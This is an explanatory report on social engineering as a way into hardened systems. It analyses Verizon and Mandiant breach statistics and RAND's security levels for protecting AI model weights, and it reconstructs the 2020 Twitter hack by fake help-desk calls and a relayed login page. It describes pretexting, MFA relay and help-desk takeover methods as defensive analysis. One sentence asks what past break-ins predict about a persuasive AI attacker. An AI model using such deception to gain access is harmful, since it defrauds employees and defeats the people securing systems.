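# Social engineering as the dominant route into hardened computer systems

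## What social engineering is and how break-ins are described

In computer security, social engineering means using deception or pressure to get a person to do something that gives an attacker access or information. The person might read out a password, approve a login, open a file or hold a door. NIST's *social engineering* entry, in the US standards institute's glossary, defines it more narrowly, as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information that helps in attacking a system. According to MITRE CAPEC's *Manipulate Human Behavior*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, many of the techniques involve no outright deception, since a target who feels comfortable with the attacker may reveal something by accident. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering*, from a sister catalogue, also includes threatening people with repercussions so that they act in a hurry.

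### The main forms

Phishing is the sending of deceptive messages meant to make recipients click a link, log in or open a file. Even amateurs can send them in enormous quantities. Spear phishing uses messages written for one particular person or small group, which takes a little more work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies can protect their models from theft, describes spear phishing as very common and as needing only minimal investment per target.

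Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone. A caller can hear the target's doubts and respond to them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, separates voice phishing from email phishing because automated controls are much less effective when a live person steers the conversation. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the summary of the telecoms company's yearly study of breaches, also reports that attackers are turning to voice and other phone-based techniques.

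Pretexting means building trust through an invented role or situation, such as posing as a colleague. VERIS, the coding scheme behind Verizon's study, distinguishes pretexting from phishing by its invented scenario. In the version published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a phone call from someone posing as a colleague counts as both, but a fake Google login page is phishing and not really pretexting, because it comes with no story.

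In *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, given to a US Senate committee in March 2000, the hacker Kevin Mitnick described a pure case of pretexting. He telephoned staff at the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration and learned the name of the target system, the commands they used and their jargon. He then called other employees, posed as a colleague with computer trouble, and had them run the commands for him, which got him confidential taxpayer information without touching a computer himself.

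Bribery and recruitment of staff are borderline cases of social engineering. RAND puts them in a separate category, human intelligence, along with extortion and the planting of job candidates, and Mandiant counts employees who sell their logins as insider threats. But bribery and recruitment often involve deception. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal who they are or what they want, and can fit their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, a recruiter can appeal to transparency when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. The payment can also be disguised, for instance as a fee for trying out a new product.

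### What falls outside

People cause many break-ins without being deceived. RAND gives two examples. In 2021, a server misconfigured by mistake exposed the logins to internal systems at Verkada, a maker of security cameras. In 2012, hackers reached Dropbox users' credentials with a password that an employee had reused and that had leaked in a breach of LinkedIn. The employee was careless, but nobody had deceived them. It is also not social engineering when an insider copies files out of greed or anger with no outsider involved.

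Some cases are hard to classify. Most of the malicious insiders Mandiant encountered in 2025 were North Korean IT workers, who typically take remote jobs under false identities. They appear in the statistics as insiders, but they got their jobs by deceiving the employer.

### Logins, help desks and software flaws

A password works for anyone who learns it. Attackers guess passwords, buy them from earlier leaks, or ask users for them. Credential abuse includes logging in with a real user's stolen password and using a stolen session token, which a website leaves in the browser so that the user need not log in again on every page.

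Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof in addition to the password, such as a code, a phone prompt or a hardware key. It stops an attacker who has only the password, but it is much less effective against one who is talking to the user, because people can pass on a code as easily as a password. Mitnick got into Motorola's systems this way before his arrest in 1995. He explained in his written statement to the Senate that Motorola's security device required a fixed PIN and a pass code that changed every 60 seconds. Each time he wanted to get in, he phoned the operations centre and asked for the current code. He then persuaded employees to open an account for him on one machine, and an engineer to give him the password to another.

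The modern equivalent is a false login page that forwards the password and the code to the real site while the victim types. RAND cites a phishing service that can get past multi-factor logins and rents for $400 a month. Hardware security keys largely prevent this attack. A key works only on the website where the user registered it, and it gives the user no code to read out. Security staff therefore call such logins phishing-resistant.

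People also lose phones and forget passwords, so organisations run help desks, whose staff can reset a password or register a new device. A help desk can replace every proof of identity that the login requires, sometimes after only a conversation. Mandiant describes a criminal group, UNC3944, whose activity overlaps with what public reports call Scattered Spider. Its members posed as employees and asked help desks for a new password or a change to their multi-factor settings.

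An exploit is the use of a software flaw to get in or gain control. Once the maker learns of a flaw, it usually issues a fix, called a patch, but the flaw stays useful against everyone who has not installed the patch. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, and a single one sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Some exploits need no mistake by the victim. The surveillance firm NSO Group gave its clients a way into iPhones whose owners had not clicked on anything.

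### The steps of an intrusion

Investigators describe a break-in as a sequence of steps, because the first entry rarely gives the attacker the access he wants. He starts by researching who works at the target, what software it runs and which suppliers it uses. Much of this information is public, and some comes from harmless-sounding telephone calls, a practice Mitnick called information mining.

The attacker then gains first entry. The route he uses is called the initial access vector, and breach statistics often classify break-ins by it. At this point he typically controls one ordinary account or one unimportant machine. He needs higher privileges, meaning an administrator's rights, and he needs to move to other machines. According to RAND's account of the Sands Hotel hack, the intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's login from it, and used that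 login to compromise the rest of the network. The attacker reaches his goal only after these steps. It may be to copy data, move money or lock up files for ransom.

Mandiant reports a growing number of cases in which one group breaks in and passes the access to another, sometimes in under 30 seconds. Across its 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days.

A single break-in can combine social engineering with software exploits. In an invented example, a thief wants a manufacturer's drawings of a new pump. He finds the name of a purchasing clerk on the company's website and sends her what looks like a supplier's invoice. When she opens it, the file exploits a flaw in her outdated document reader and gives him control of her laptop. He then uses a second flaw, in a file server, to make himself an administrator, and he copies the drawings. The attempt would have failed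 if the clerk had deleted the message or if the company had kept its software up to date. A table of how intruders first got in would probably record the case as phishing, and a survey of exploited flaws would include it twice, both correctly.

Real cases raise the same difficulty. In Operation Aurora, intruders stole trade secrets from Google and other large US companies. RAND lists it as an attack through software vulnerabilities, but adds that the intruders carried it out through a targeted phishing campaign.

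### Degrees of hardening

A hardened system is one whose owner has deliberately closed the easy ways in through its software, staff and premises. Hardening comes in degrees, so the claim that deception defeats hardened systems means little without knowing how hardened they were. RAND's study defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each corresponding to the strongest attacker that the system can probably stop. RAND developed this scale for the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, and drew on interviews with about thirty experts.

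| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures that concern people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate efforts | Hardware keys for sensitive actions; regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider threat programme |
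| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Occasional integrity tests of employees; a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; protection of key individuals |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt to specify its requirements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

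The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An outsider who deceives an employee through social engineering can do much of what that employee can do, so measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders. At SL3, defenders must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. To contain him, they use two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

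These measures protect files better than they protect knowledge. A later RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, which are held partly in documents and messages and partly in people's heads. This knowledge is far harder to contain than files, and an attacker may need only a conversation to get some of it.

### The "weakest link"

The best-known statements of the claim that people are the weak point of computer security came from two men around 2000. One of them, Kevin Mitnick, told US senators six weeks after leaving prison that companies spent millions on firewalls and encryption and that the money was wasted, because none of it addressed "the weakest link in the security chain", the people who use and run the systems. He said that deceiving people by telephone had worked so well that he rarely had to attempt a technical attack.

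Mitnick was speaking of his own career, and he closed by offering the committee his expertise. Senator Joseph Lieberman then asked him whether most hacking worked this way. Mitnick answered that most of his own had, but that most hacking by others exploited flaws in operating systems and applications, with tools that anyone could download. In his written statement, he locates the weakness slightly differently, in the "verification mechanisms" that employees use to check that a caller is who he claims to be, which an organisation can correct without finding better people.

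The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) put the claim more sharply in his October newsletter: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." He divided attacks into physical attacks on wires and machines, syntactic attacks on the logic of software, and semantic attacks on the meaning people give to what they read. His leading example, a hoax rather than a break-in, was a forged press release that cut the share price of the company Emulex by 61% before the truth came out.

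Schneier was more guarded in *Secrets and Lies*, his book of the same year. As a consultant he had found weak points in hardware, software and networks as well as in people, and in the chapter *The Human Factor* he wrote that people "often" represent the weakest link. He went further in a 2004 article from the Computer Crime Research Center, arguing that the weakest point depends on the attacker's resources, time and expertise. On that view, a gang of teenagers and an intelligence service may find different weakest links in the same company.

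The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Social engineering* guidance still calls the method one of the most effective ways to compromise systems, often more successful than advanced technical exploits. Recent figures only partly support this. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon found a human element in 62% of breaches, but software flaws were the most common way in. Mandiant also found that exploits were the most common route, accounting for 32% of the 2025 investigations in which it could identify one, compared with 11% for voice phishing and 6% for email phishing.

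How often do attackers get in by deceiving people, and why do they choose that route? Does it still work against the best-defended targets, and what can we predict from past break-ins about an AI attacker that is good at persuasion?

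## Verizon's "human element" figure and what breach statistics count

The best-known estimate of how often attackers get in through people is Verizon's "human element" figure, which was 62% of breaches in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The report also gives two much lower figures, which count different things. Verizon found social actions, its term for deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people, in 21% of breaches. It found that phishing or pretexting was the first step in 22% of the breaches for which it looked at first steps.

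### How Verizon compiles its report

Verizon's annual breach report draws on cases from almost a hundred organisations, including firms that investigate break-ins, police forces and cyber insurers, as well as Verizon's own paid investigations and publicly disclosed cases. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, with victims in 145 countries.

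An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A breach is an incident in which data demonstrably reached someone who had no right to it. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding is an incident but usually not a breach. The human element figure covers breaches only, so it leaves out deceptions that yielded no data. Verizon's Social Engineering category had 5,302 incidents in the 2026 edition, of which 3,814 were breaches.

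Contributors keep records in different formats, which Verizon converts into the VERIS coding scheme. VERIS has seven categories of action: hacking, malware, social, error, misuse, physical and environmental. One breach can involve several. If an attacker phishes an employee, logs in with the stolen password and installs ransomware, the record will include social, hacking and malware actions. The percentages therefore add up to more than 100. In 2026, hacking appeared in 64% of breaches, malware in 63% and social actions in 21%.

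When a contributor does not know some detail of a case, Verizon leaves the case out of the sample for that detail. This rule is reasonable, but it means the percentages describe only the cases that investigators managed to reconstruct.

### What counts as human

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* counts a breach as involving the human element if a person was a "gating factor" in one of its steps, meaning the breach could not have progressed without something the person did. Answering the phone, clicking on an email or visiting a website all qualify if the person meant no harm, but a fully automated chain of exploits does not. Verizon acknowledges that the line is somewhat arbitrary, since all breaches involve humans to some degree. For example, an administrator who leaves a server unpatched for months has also contributed to a break-in, but an exploit against that server counts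 as automated.

DomainTools, a security company that contributes data to Verizon, breaks down the human element figure for 2025. Credential abuse occurred in 32% of breaches, social actions in 23%, errors in 14% and malware interaction in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the 60% for the human element as a whole, because the components overlap. When an attacker phishes a password and then logs in with it, the breach counts under both social actions and credential abuse. Errors rarely overlap with the other components.

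Of the four components, only social actions involve deception or pressure by definition. They account for 23 of the 60 percentage points, so more than three-fifths of the human element had no recorded social action. Malware interaction means opening an attachment or downloading a harmful program, and it often involves a trick. Even counting all of it as deception, with no overlap with social actions, brings the total to only 30% of breaches, or half of the human element.

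The other half consists of errors and stolen logins. Most errors don't involve an attacker. The most common error in the 2026 data was misdelivery, which means sending data to the wrong recipient and made up 61% of error cases. Stolen logins are harder to classify, because an attacker can get one with or without deceiving anyone. For example, developers sometimes accidentally publish passwords and access keys in public code repositories, and Verizon found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with them.

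### From over 80% to 62%

Verizon's published figure has fallen considerably. SANS (2023), a security training organisation, reported that the human element figure in that year's edition was 74%, almost 10% lower than the year before, which puts the 2022 figure above 80%. Much of the decline since then comes from changes in how Verizon counts.

| Edition | Human element as published | Changes to the count |
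|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Above 80% | Old formula, with malicious insiders |
| 2023 | 74% | Old formula |
| 2024 | 68% | Malicious insiders left out; 76% by the old formula |
| 2025 | 60% | Figure for 2024 corrected to 61% |
| 2026 | 62% | Same test as in 2025 |

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) was the first to exclude insiders from the figure. The analysts wanted the figure to indicate what security training could improve, and training is unlikely to stop an employee who steals on purpose. Under the old definition, the figure would have risen from 74% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, so the reported drop to 68% was entirely due to the new definition.

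A year later Verizon lowered the human element figure from 68% to 61% by moving one type of blackmail back to the ransomware category. In these cases, criminals steal data and threaten to publish it, but don't encrypt anything. For the 2024 edition, the analysts had recorded them as extortion, which VERIS treats as a social action. But the threat came after the theft, and the break-ins were mostly automated.

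On the corrected basis, the last three figures are 61%, 60% and 62%, which is practically flat, and Verizon says the latest rise does not warrant extensive analysis. There may still have been a real decline earlier, but a smaller one than the published series shows. When the analysts recalculated the older years for the 2025 edition, they still saw a "gentle drop" since 2022, which they connected with the growing use of exploits.

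The results also depend on who contributes data. In 2024, Verizon received data from several new bodies that collect legally required breach notifications, and the share of breaches involving errors rose to 28%. This confirmed the analysts' suspicion that errors are more common than press reports and professional investigations suggest. The share was 14% in the next edition, and greater care by employees is unlikely to explain a drop that large in one year. Verizon states a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches as a whole in 2026, but this covers only random sampling variation, not changes in contributors.

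### How attackers first got in

The first step of a break-in is a better measure of which route attackers take than the human element. Verizon's analysis of first steps excludes errors and insider misuse, and it assigns each breach to a single route. In 2026 the first step was an exploit in 31% of cases, phishing in 16%, credential abuse in 13% and pretexting in 6%.

Attackers demonstrably began by deceiving someone in 22% of cases, the combined share for phishing and pretexting. Stolen logins account for another 13%. Some of these must also have come from deception, and if all of them did, the share would be 35%. Exploits account for 31%, so deception would match them only if attackers obtained about 70% of the stolen logins (9 of the 13 percentage points) by tricking somebody.

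Verizon's team told SANS in 2023 that a huge percentage of credential theft happens through phishing, but that they often could not prove where a stolen password came from. Verizon repeated the point in 2025, explaining that a phishing message may have gone unnoticed or reached the employee somewhere the employer could not see.

Attackers can also get passwords through a large criminal trade, without any contact with the victim organisation. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy the logins saved on a computer. Verizon searched infostealer records and criminal marketplaces for the ransomware victims of 2024, and found internet domains belonging to 54% of them and company email addresses belonging to 40%. According to the 2026 edition, access to an ordinary account typically sells for about $700 and access to an administrator's account for about $1,300. Infostealers can spread through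 deception, such as fake download pages, but the person deceived may have been looking for a game at home. Some attackers simply guess passwords. So 35% is an upper extreme, and the real share is probably some way below it.

The 2026 edition is harder to compare with earlier ones because it was the first in which Verizon listed pretexting as a separate first step. Verizon had previously counted some cases where an attacker talked an employee into giving them access as credential abuse. Credential abuse fell from 22% in the 2025 edition to 13% in 2026, but it would have been 16% without the new category, so relabelling explains three of the nine percentage points.

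Phishing stayed at 16%, and pretexting was about as common overall as in the previous edition. Verizon added pretexting to the list because a number of prominent ransomware attacks had begun that way. That addition, rather than a rise in direct deception, took the total from 16% to 22% in a year.

In Verizon's data, attackers use stolen logins more often after they are inside than to get in. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which it was the first step. Exploits occurred in 32% of breaches and were the first step in 31%, so when attackers use an exploit, it is usually to get in.

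Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise of exploits, from 20% to 31% in a year, to slow patching, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations had more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier. They fully fixed 26% of those found on their systems, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days.

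The averages hide large differences between industries. In manufacturing, Verizon found exploits to be the first step in 38% of breaches and phishing in 13%. In finance and insurance, the figures were 22% and 20%. The industry figures do not show pretexting separately, but if it began even a few per cent of breaches in finance, deception would be a more common first step there than exploits.

### Mandiant's cases and the cloud

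In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, at 32%, while voice and email phishing together made up 17%. Even if all stolen credentials (9%) were also counted as deception, the total would be 26%, still below exploits.

Some other cases also began with a person who was tricked into downloading a fake program, but Mandiant's categories do not separate them out. In 10% of cases, a different group had already broken in and passed on its access, and Mandiant records these as "prior compromise" however the first group got in. A further 8% began with a web compromise, a category that includes malicious advertisements and manipulated search results as well as attacks that need no deception. Counting every case in both categories as deception would raise the total to 44%, which is certainly too high.

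Email phishing has declined steadily in these investigations, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Mandiant attributes the decline to better technical controls and reports that attackers have turned to phone calls instead, often to IT help desks.

In break-ins to cloud systems, which companies use over the internet instead of running them on their own premises, the order is reversed:

| First step, 2025 | All Mandiant investigations | Cloud investigations |
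|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Access through another company | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |

Here direct deception comes to 38%, more than six times the share of exploits. One likely reason is that cloud providers patch the servers that companies would otherwise have to patch themselves, while customers look after their own accounts and permissions, a division that Verizon also describes. An attacker who wants one customer's data therefore has to get past a login, and the simplest way may be to call someone who can grant access.

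The figures also depend on a few very active groups. SecurityWeek (2026) attributes voice phishing's lead largely to two of them, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Mandiant found that callers in a campaign during the first half of 2025 had persuaded employees at many organisations to hand over credentials and to connect an altered version of a legitimate business application that gave the callers access to the organisations' data. If such a group disbanded or changed its methods, voice phishing's share could drop sharply even if no cloud service had become safer.

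The results also depend on what is meant by the cloud. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) quotes Google's finding that software exploitation had overtaken credentials for the first time as the main way into Google Cloud. Attackers entered through third-party software in 44.5% of cases. The apparent conflict with Mandiant's result may arise because many Google Cloud customers rent computing power and run software of their own choice on it, which they must patch themselves. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) also describes identity compromise, meaning the misuse of somebody's login or access rights, as underpinning 83% of compromises. Both findings can be right because an attacker who enters through a software flaw may then use stolen logins.

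The route in also varies with the type of attacker. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the three most common routes were prior compromise (30%), exploits (27%) and brute-force password guessing (20%). In the espionage breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition, exploits were the first step 70% of the time.

### A share of breaches is not a success rate

All of these percentages are based only on successful break-ins, sorted by how the attackers got in, so they don't measure how likely an attempt is to succeed. To find a method's success rate, we would also need to know how often attackers tried it and failed.

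An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 breaches in a year, with the first steps distributed roughly as in Verizon's data. Suppose also that we know the number of attempts, which in reality we do not.

| First step | Attempts | Breaches | Share of breaches | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 310,000 | 31 | 31% | 1 in 10,000 |
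| Phishing email | 1,600,000 | 16 | 16% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Call with an invented story | 60 | 6 | 6% | 1 in 10 |
| Everything else | Unknown | 47 | 47% | Unknown |

In this example, calls have the smallest share of the three methods and by far the highest success rate. Calls are rare because a person has to prepare and make each one. If the numbers of attempts were different, the same shares could occur with the success rates ranked in the opposite order.

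The shares can also change while the success rates of phishing and calls stay constant. If attackers make 120 calls instead of 60, they get in 12 times, and calls account for 11% of 106 breaches. If they still make 60 calls but companies improve their patching, exploits might succeed only 10 times instead of 31. The total then falls to 79 breaches, and the combined share of phishing and calls rises from 22% to 28%. A newspaper might report that social engineering is increasing, although attackers deceived as many people as before.

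Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, warns that the presence of ransomware in 48% of breaches does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. A case appears in the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a contributor had enough information about it, so companies that fended off their attackers are missing. He advises organisations to start from the figures and adjust them using their own record and the results of tests on their defences.

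Data on failed attempts exist but are hard to connect with breaches. For the same edition, Verizon analysed about 3.7 billion records of attacks from email security filters and counted 3,814 breaches in its Social Engineering group. The two figures come from different sets of organisations, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid success rate, but successful deceptions are evidently a tiny fraction of what attackers send. Simulated phishing campaigns count every attempt, and their median click rate was 1.4%, although a breach requires much more than a click.

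### Missing cases and commercial interests

The four entry routes that Verizon lists for 2026 add up to 66%. The remaining third includes less common routes and probably many cases in which nobody established how the attacker got in. Verizon acknowledged in 2024 that its data contained many unknown actions. Fake download pages, which VERIS codes as "baiting", are also outside the four listed routes. The bounds of 22% and 35% therefore apply only to those four. If much of the remaining third began with deception, the true share could be higher than 35%.

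Breach statistics may undercount deception. Verizon describes a common scheme in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with junk mail, then pose as the help desk and offer to fix the problem. The employee shares his screen through a company-approved tool. No malicious code runs at this stage, so security software has little to detect. Fraud is also less visible than data theft. SANS notes that companies have to disclose data breaches but not the loss of money, and that almost half of the successful phishing incidents in the 2023 edition were messages from impostors asking for payments or changes to bank details.

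Ransomware has the opposite problem, because the attackers advertise it. In the 2025 edition, the attackers' own announcements accounted for 96% of the known discoveries of breaches. Verizon had so many ransomware cases that it used only a sample, to keep them from swamping the rest of the data. For 2026 it expanded its bulk collection of data on large public extortion and espionage campaigns. This may have raised the share of exploits, since a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims. Verizon also found that the median ransomware group had received payments from only about 9% of the victims it named, and suspects that the groups make up some victims or recycle old ones.

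Mandiant's sample has a different bias because it consists of organisations whose cases came to one firm, and 17% of the 2025 investigations were in the high-tech sector. Neither company claims its sample represents all break-ins. Both put exploits at just over 30%, which is some reassurance, but their cases may overlap, and the same large campaigns influence both.

Most of the companies that supply and publicise these figures also sell protection. Mimecast, which contributes data to Verizon and sells products against risks from employees, summarised the 2026 edition under a heading that called the human element "still the dominant variable", and cited the 62%. Tenable, also a contributor, sells tools for finding unpatched software. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) led with exploits as the top way in and cited the 31%. Both companies quoted Verizon correctly. Verizon and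 Mandiant also have a commercial interest, since they investigate break-ins for paying clients.

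## Twitter, July 2020: employees called by a false help desk

On 15 July 2020, hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and dozens of others to post promises to double any bitcoin sent to a certain address. The hackers, a small group led by Graham Ivan Clark, a 17-year-old in Florida, had taken over the accounts by telephoning Twitter employees and posing as the company's help desk. Twitter, federal prosecutors and the New York State Department of Financial Services all published accounts of the attack, so its steps are unusually well known. The New York regulator investigated because the victims included cryptocurrency companies that it supervises.

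### The calls and the false login page

The first calls came on the afternoon of 14 July, according to the regulator's account quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The callers said they were from the IT help desk and were responding to a problem with the employee's VPN, the encrypted connection staff used to reach the company's network from home. VPN problems had been common since Twitter switched to remote work in March because of the pandemic, so the story would have sounded plausible to almost any employee. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*, the callers had also researched the job titles and functions of Twitter's employees.

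The callers directed employees to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar web address. According to the regulator, quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, the attackers entered an employee's login details on the real page while he typed them into the false one. Twitter's system then sent the employee a request to confirm the login, and some confirmed it.

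This request was genuine, although SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* describes it as fake, so approving it let the attackers in. The employee expected a prompt and approved it because he believed he was confirming his own login. A prompt of this kind establishes that the right person is holding the phone, but it does not connect his approval with the page he is looking at. Saving Journalism's *Revisiting the Twitter Hack* (2021), a newsletter's review of the court papers and press coverage, suggests that the employees did not notice that the login came from the wrong internet address. That is hard to notice while talking to someone who seems to be from the help desk. A hardware key would have stopped the attack at this point.

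Four employees gave the attackers their login details, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (Cooley, 2020). The regulator says only that the attackers called "several" employees, so the success rate is unknown. But even if they called a hundred, the rate would be 4%, well above the median click rate Verizon found in simulated phishing campaigns.

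### From the first victim to the support tools

The first employee who fell for the story had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. His login still opened Twitter's internal websites, including pages that explained how to reach other internal applications. The attackers read these pages, worked out which employees had the access they wanted, and targeted those employees on 15 July. According to SecurityWeek, some of these employees handled sensitive legal requests from around the world. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) likewise describes how the attackers used the first logins to learn about the company's processes, then used this knowledge to target people with access to the support tools.

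According to an affidavit filed in Florida and reported in Bloomberg Law's *‘Mastermind’ Accused of Twitter Hack Just Out of High School* (2020), Clark instead convinced an IT employee that he was a colleague who needed a login for the customer support platform. The affidavit may describe one of the later calls or simplify the whole scheme.

Kevin Mitnick had used the same method on US government agencies decades earlier. A company cannot protect a sensitive tool just by training the people who use it, because attackers may need only one employee's account, whoever it belongs to, to find out who those people are and what a genuine request to them looks like. The attackers still have to deceive one of the tool's users, which is harder if only twenty people have access than if a thousand do.

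The support tools let the attackers change an account's email address and then reset its password. Support staff could also override users' security settings, so a strong password or a second factor on the account gave its owner little protection.

### What the attackers did with the access

The attackers first sold accounts. Some collectors pay thousands of dollars for very short usernames, which only Twitter's earliest users could register. Someone calling himself "Kirk" offered to take over any such name and told buyers that he worked for Twitter. The tax investigator Gambaryan reported in *Criminal Complaint* (2020) that a middleman in one chat passed on an offer of $5,000 for @xx and $3,000 for @dark. According to Saving Journalism, at least two people shared the name Kirk, and they cheated their customers by going back into the support tools after being paid and reversing the changes.

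Just before 2 p.m. on 15 July, the attackers hijacked several short usernames and posted pictures of Twitter's internal tool. Over the next couple of hours they took control of a dozen cryptocurrency-related accounts, including those of the exchanges Binance and Coinbase. They then moved on to celebrities, politicians and large companies, some with millions of followers.

By Twitter's count, the attackers targeted 130 accounts. They reset the passwords of 45 and tweeted from them, opened the private messages of up to 36, and downloaded the full data of seven. One of the 36 belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands.

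The regulator put the theft at about $118,000. Gambaryan traced 415 payments totaling $117,457.58, an average of about $283 each, to the main bitcoin address. Two other addresses received about $6,700, according to Montgomery's *Criminal Complaint* (2021), an FBI agent's affidavit. Several cryptocurrency companies quickly blocked their customers' transfers to the attackers. Saving Journalism estimates that the attackers would otherwise have collected about $1.6 million.

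Many people at first suspected a corrupt employee. Kirk claimed to be one, and Menn, Paul and Satter (2020) reported in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* that criminals on the forums where such usernames are traded had boasted for years of having contacts inside the company. The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. The Justice Department cited "a combination of technical breaches and social engineering" when it announced the first charges, but Twitter mentioned no software flaw in its account. The attackers apparently needed only logins that employees had given them.

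### Why reports from employees did not stop the attack

Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team. TechTarget points out that the regulator did not say what, if anything, the team did in response. So we don't know whether the team missed the warning, understood it too late, or tried to respond and failed.

The team probably had little time. Saving Journalism dates the reports to the morning of 15 July and the first takeovers of prominent accounts to 2:16 p.m. in New York, or 11:16 a.m. at Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco. If the reports came in during the morning in California, the team had a few hours at most before the takeovers.

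The reports also came from employees who had seen through the story and kept their passwords to themselves. Those who had given theirs away thought they had spoken to the help desk and had nothing to report. To stop the attack, the team would have had to infer from a few failed calls that others had succeeded, then find the compromised logins or cut off remote access while most of the company was working from home.

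After the fraudulent messages appeared publicly, Twitter severely limited or revoked its employees' access to internal systems and temporarily prevented many users from tweeting or changing their passwords.

### One day or ten weeks

The regulator describes an attack that lasted about 24 hours, and most later accounts repeat this, but other documents give earlier dates. According to one of the Florida charges, cited in *Saving Journalism*, Clark's group first got into Twitter's network around 3 May, more than ten weeks before the hijackings. The Justice Department's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* (2023) says the attackers used social engineering to get into the administrative tools in early July.

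These dates may refer to different stages. The group could have got in with one employee's login in May, spent weeks looking around, and then called employees on 14 and 15 July to reach the tools it needed. Axios' *Mastermind behind Twitter cryptocurrency hack sentenced to three years* (2021) reports that Clark later pleaded guilty to all the state charges, which gives the May date some weight. Saving Journalism also cites Twitter's statement to the FBI that the attackers had approached some employees on Slack, a workplace chat program, before telephoning them. Outsiders cannot normally send messages in a company's Slack, so the attackers may already have controlled an account there.

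If the earlier dates are right, the attack took longer to succeed than the regulator's account implies. It would still have required little more than telephones, a copied web page and patience. But the attackers would have had weeks to learn how Twitter worked, during which a company with better monitoring might have noticed them.

### How well defended Twitter was

The regulator was surprised by how easily the attackers had got into Twitter, a technology company worth $37 billion. Twitter had had no chief information security officer since December 2019, seven months before the attack. The regulator also found that Twitter had added no significant controls to compensate for the risks of remote work, although regulators had publicly warned companies about those risks.

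The most serious weakness was probably the number of people who could use the support tools. Two former employees told Menn and colleagues that more than a thousand staff and contractors had access earlier in 2020. Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner (2020), in *Twitter’s Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts*, put the number at 1,500. Former employees told them that the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and the board had been warned repeatedly about the problem since 2015. Twitter insisted that access was "strictly limited" and only for valid business reasons. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a service with 186 million daily users gets many support requests, and each of the 1,500 may have had a good reason for access. Twitter also told a congressional committee that it had "resource constraints", according to a letter from Representative Comer's office.

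A week after the attack, Dorsey told investors that the company had fallen behind in protecting its employees against social engineering and in restricting its internal tools. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief of AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that the most sensitive changes should have required more than one person's approval. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, proposed such a rule for every account with more than 10,000 followers. Under that rule, the attackers would have had to deceive two suitable employees at about the same time for each celebrity account.

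Twitter would rank low on RAND's five-level scale. It had the multi-factor login of SL1 and had started to introduce hardware keys, which RAND expects at SL2 for sensitive actions, but an employee could evidently still get into the support tools without one. It also had no general requirement that several people approve sensitive changes, an SL3 measure. The comparison is rough because RAND designed the scale for a different purpose, but it suggests that the callers beat a company whose defences were suited to little more than mass attacks. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the same calls would work against strong internal controls.

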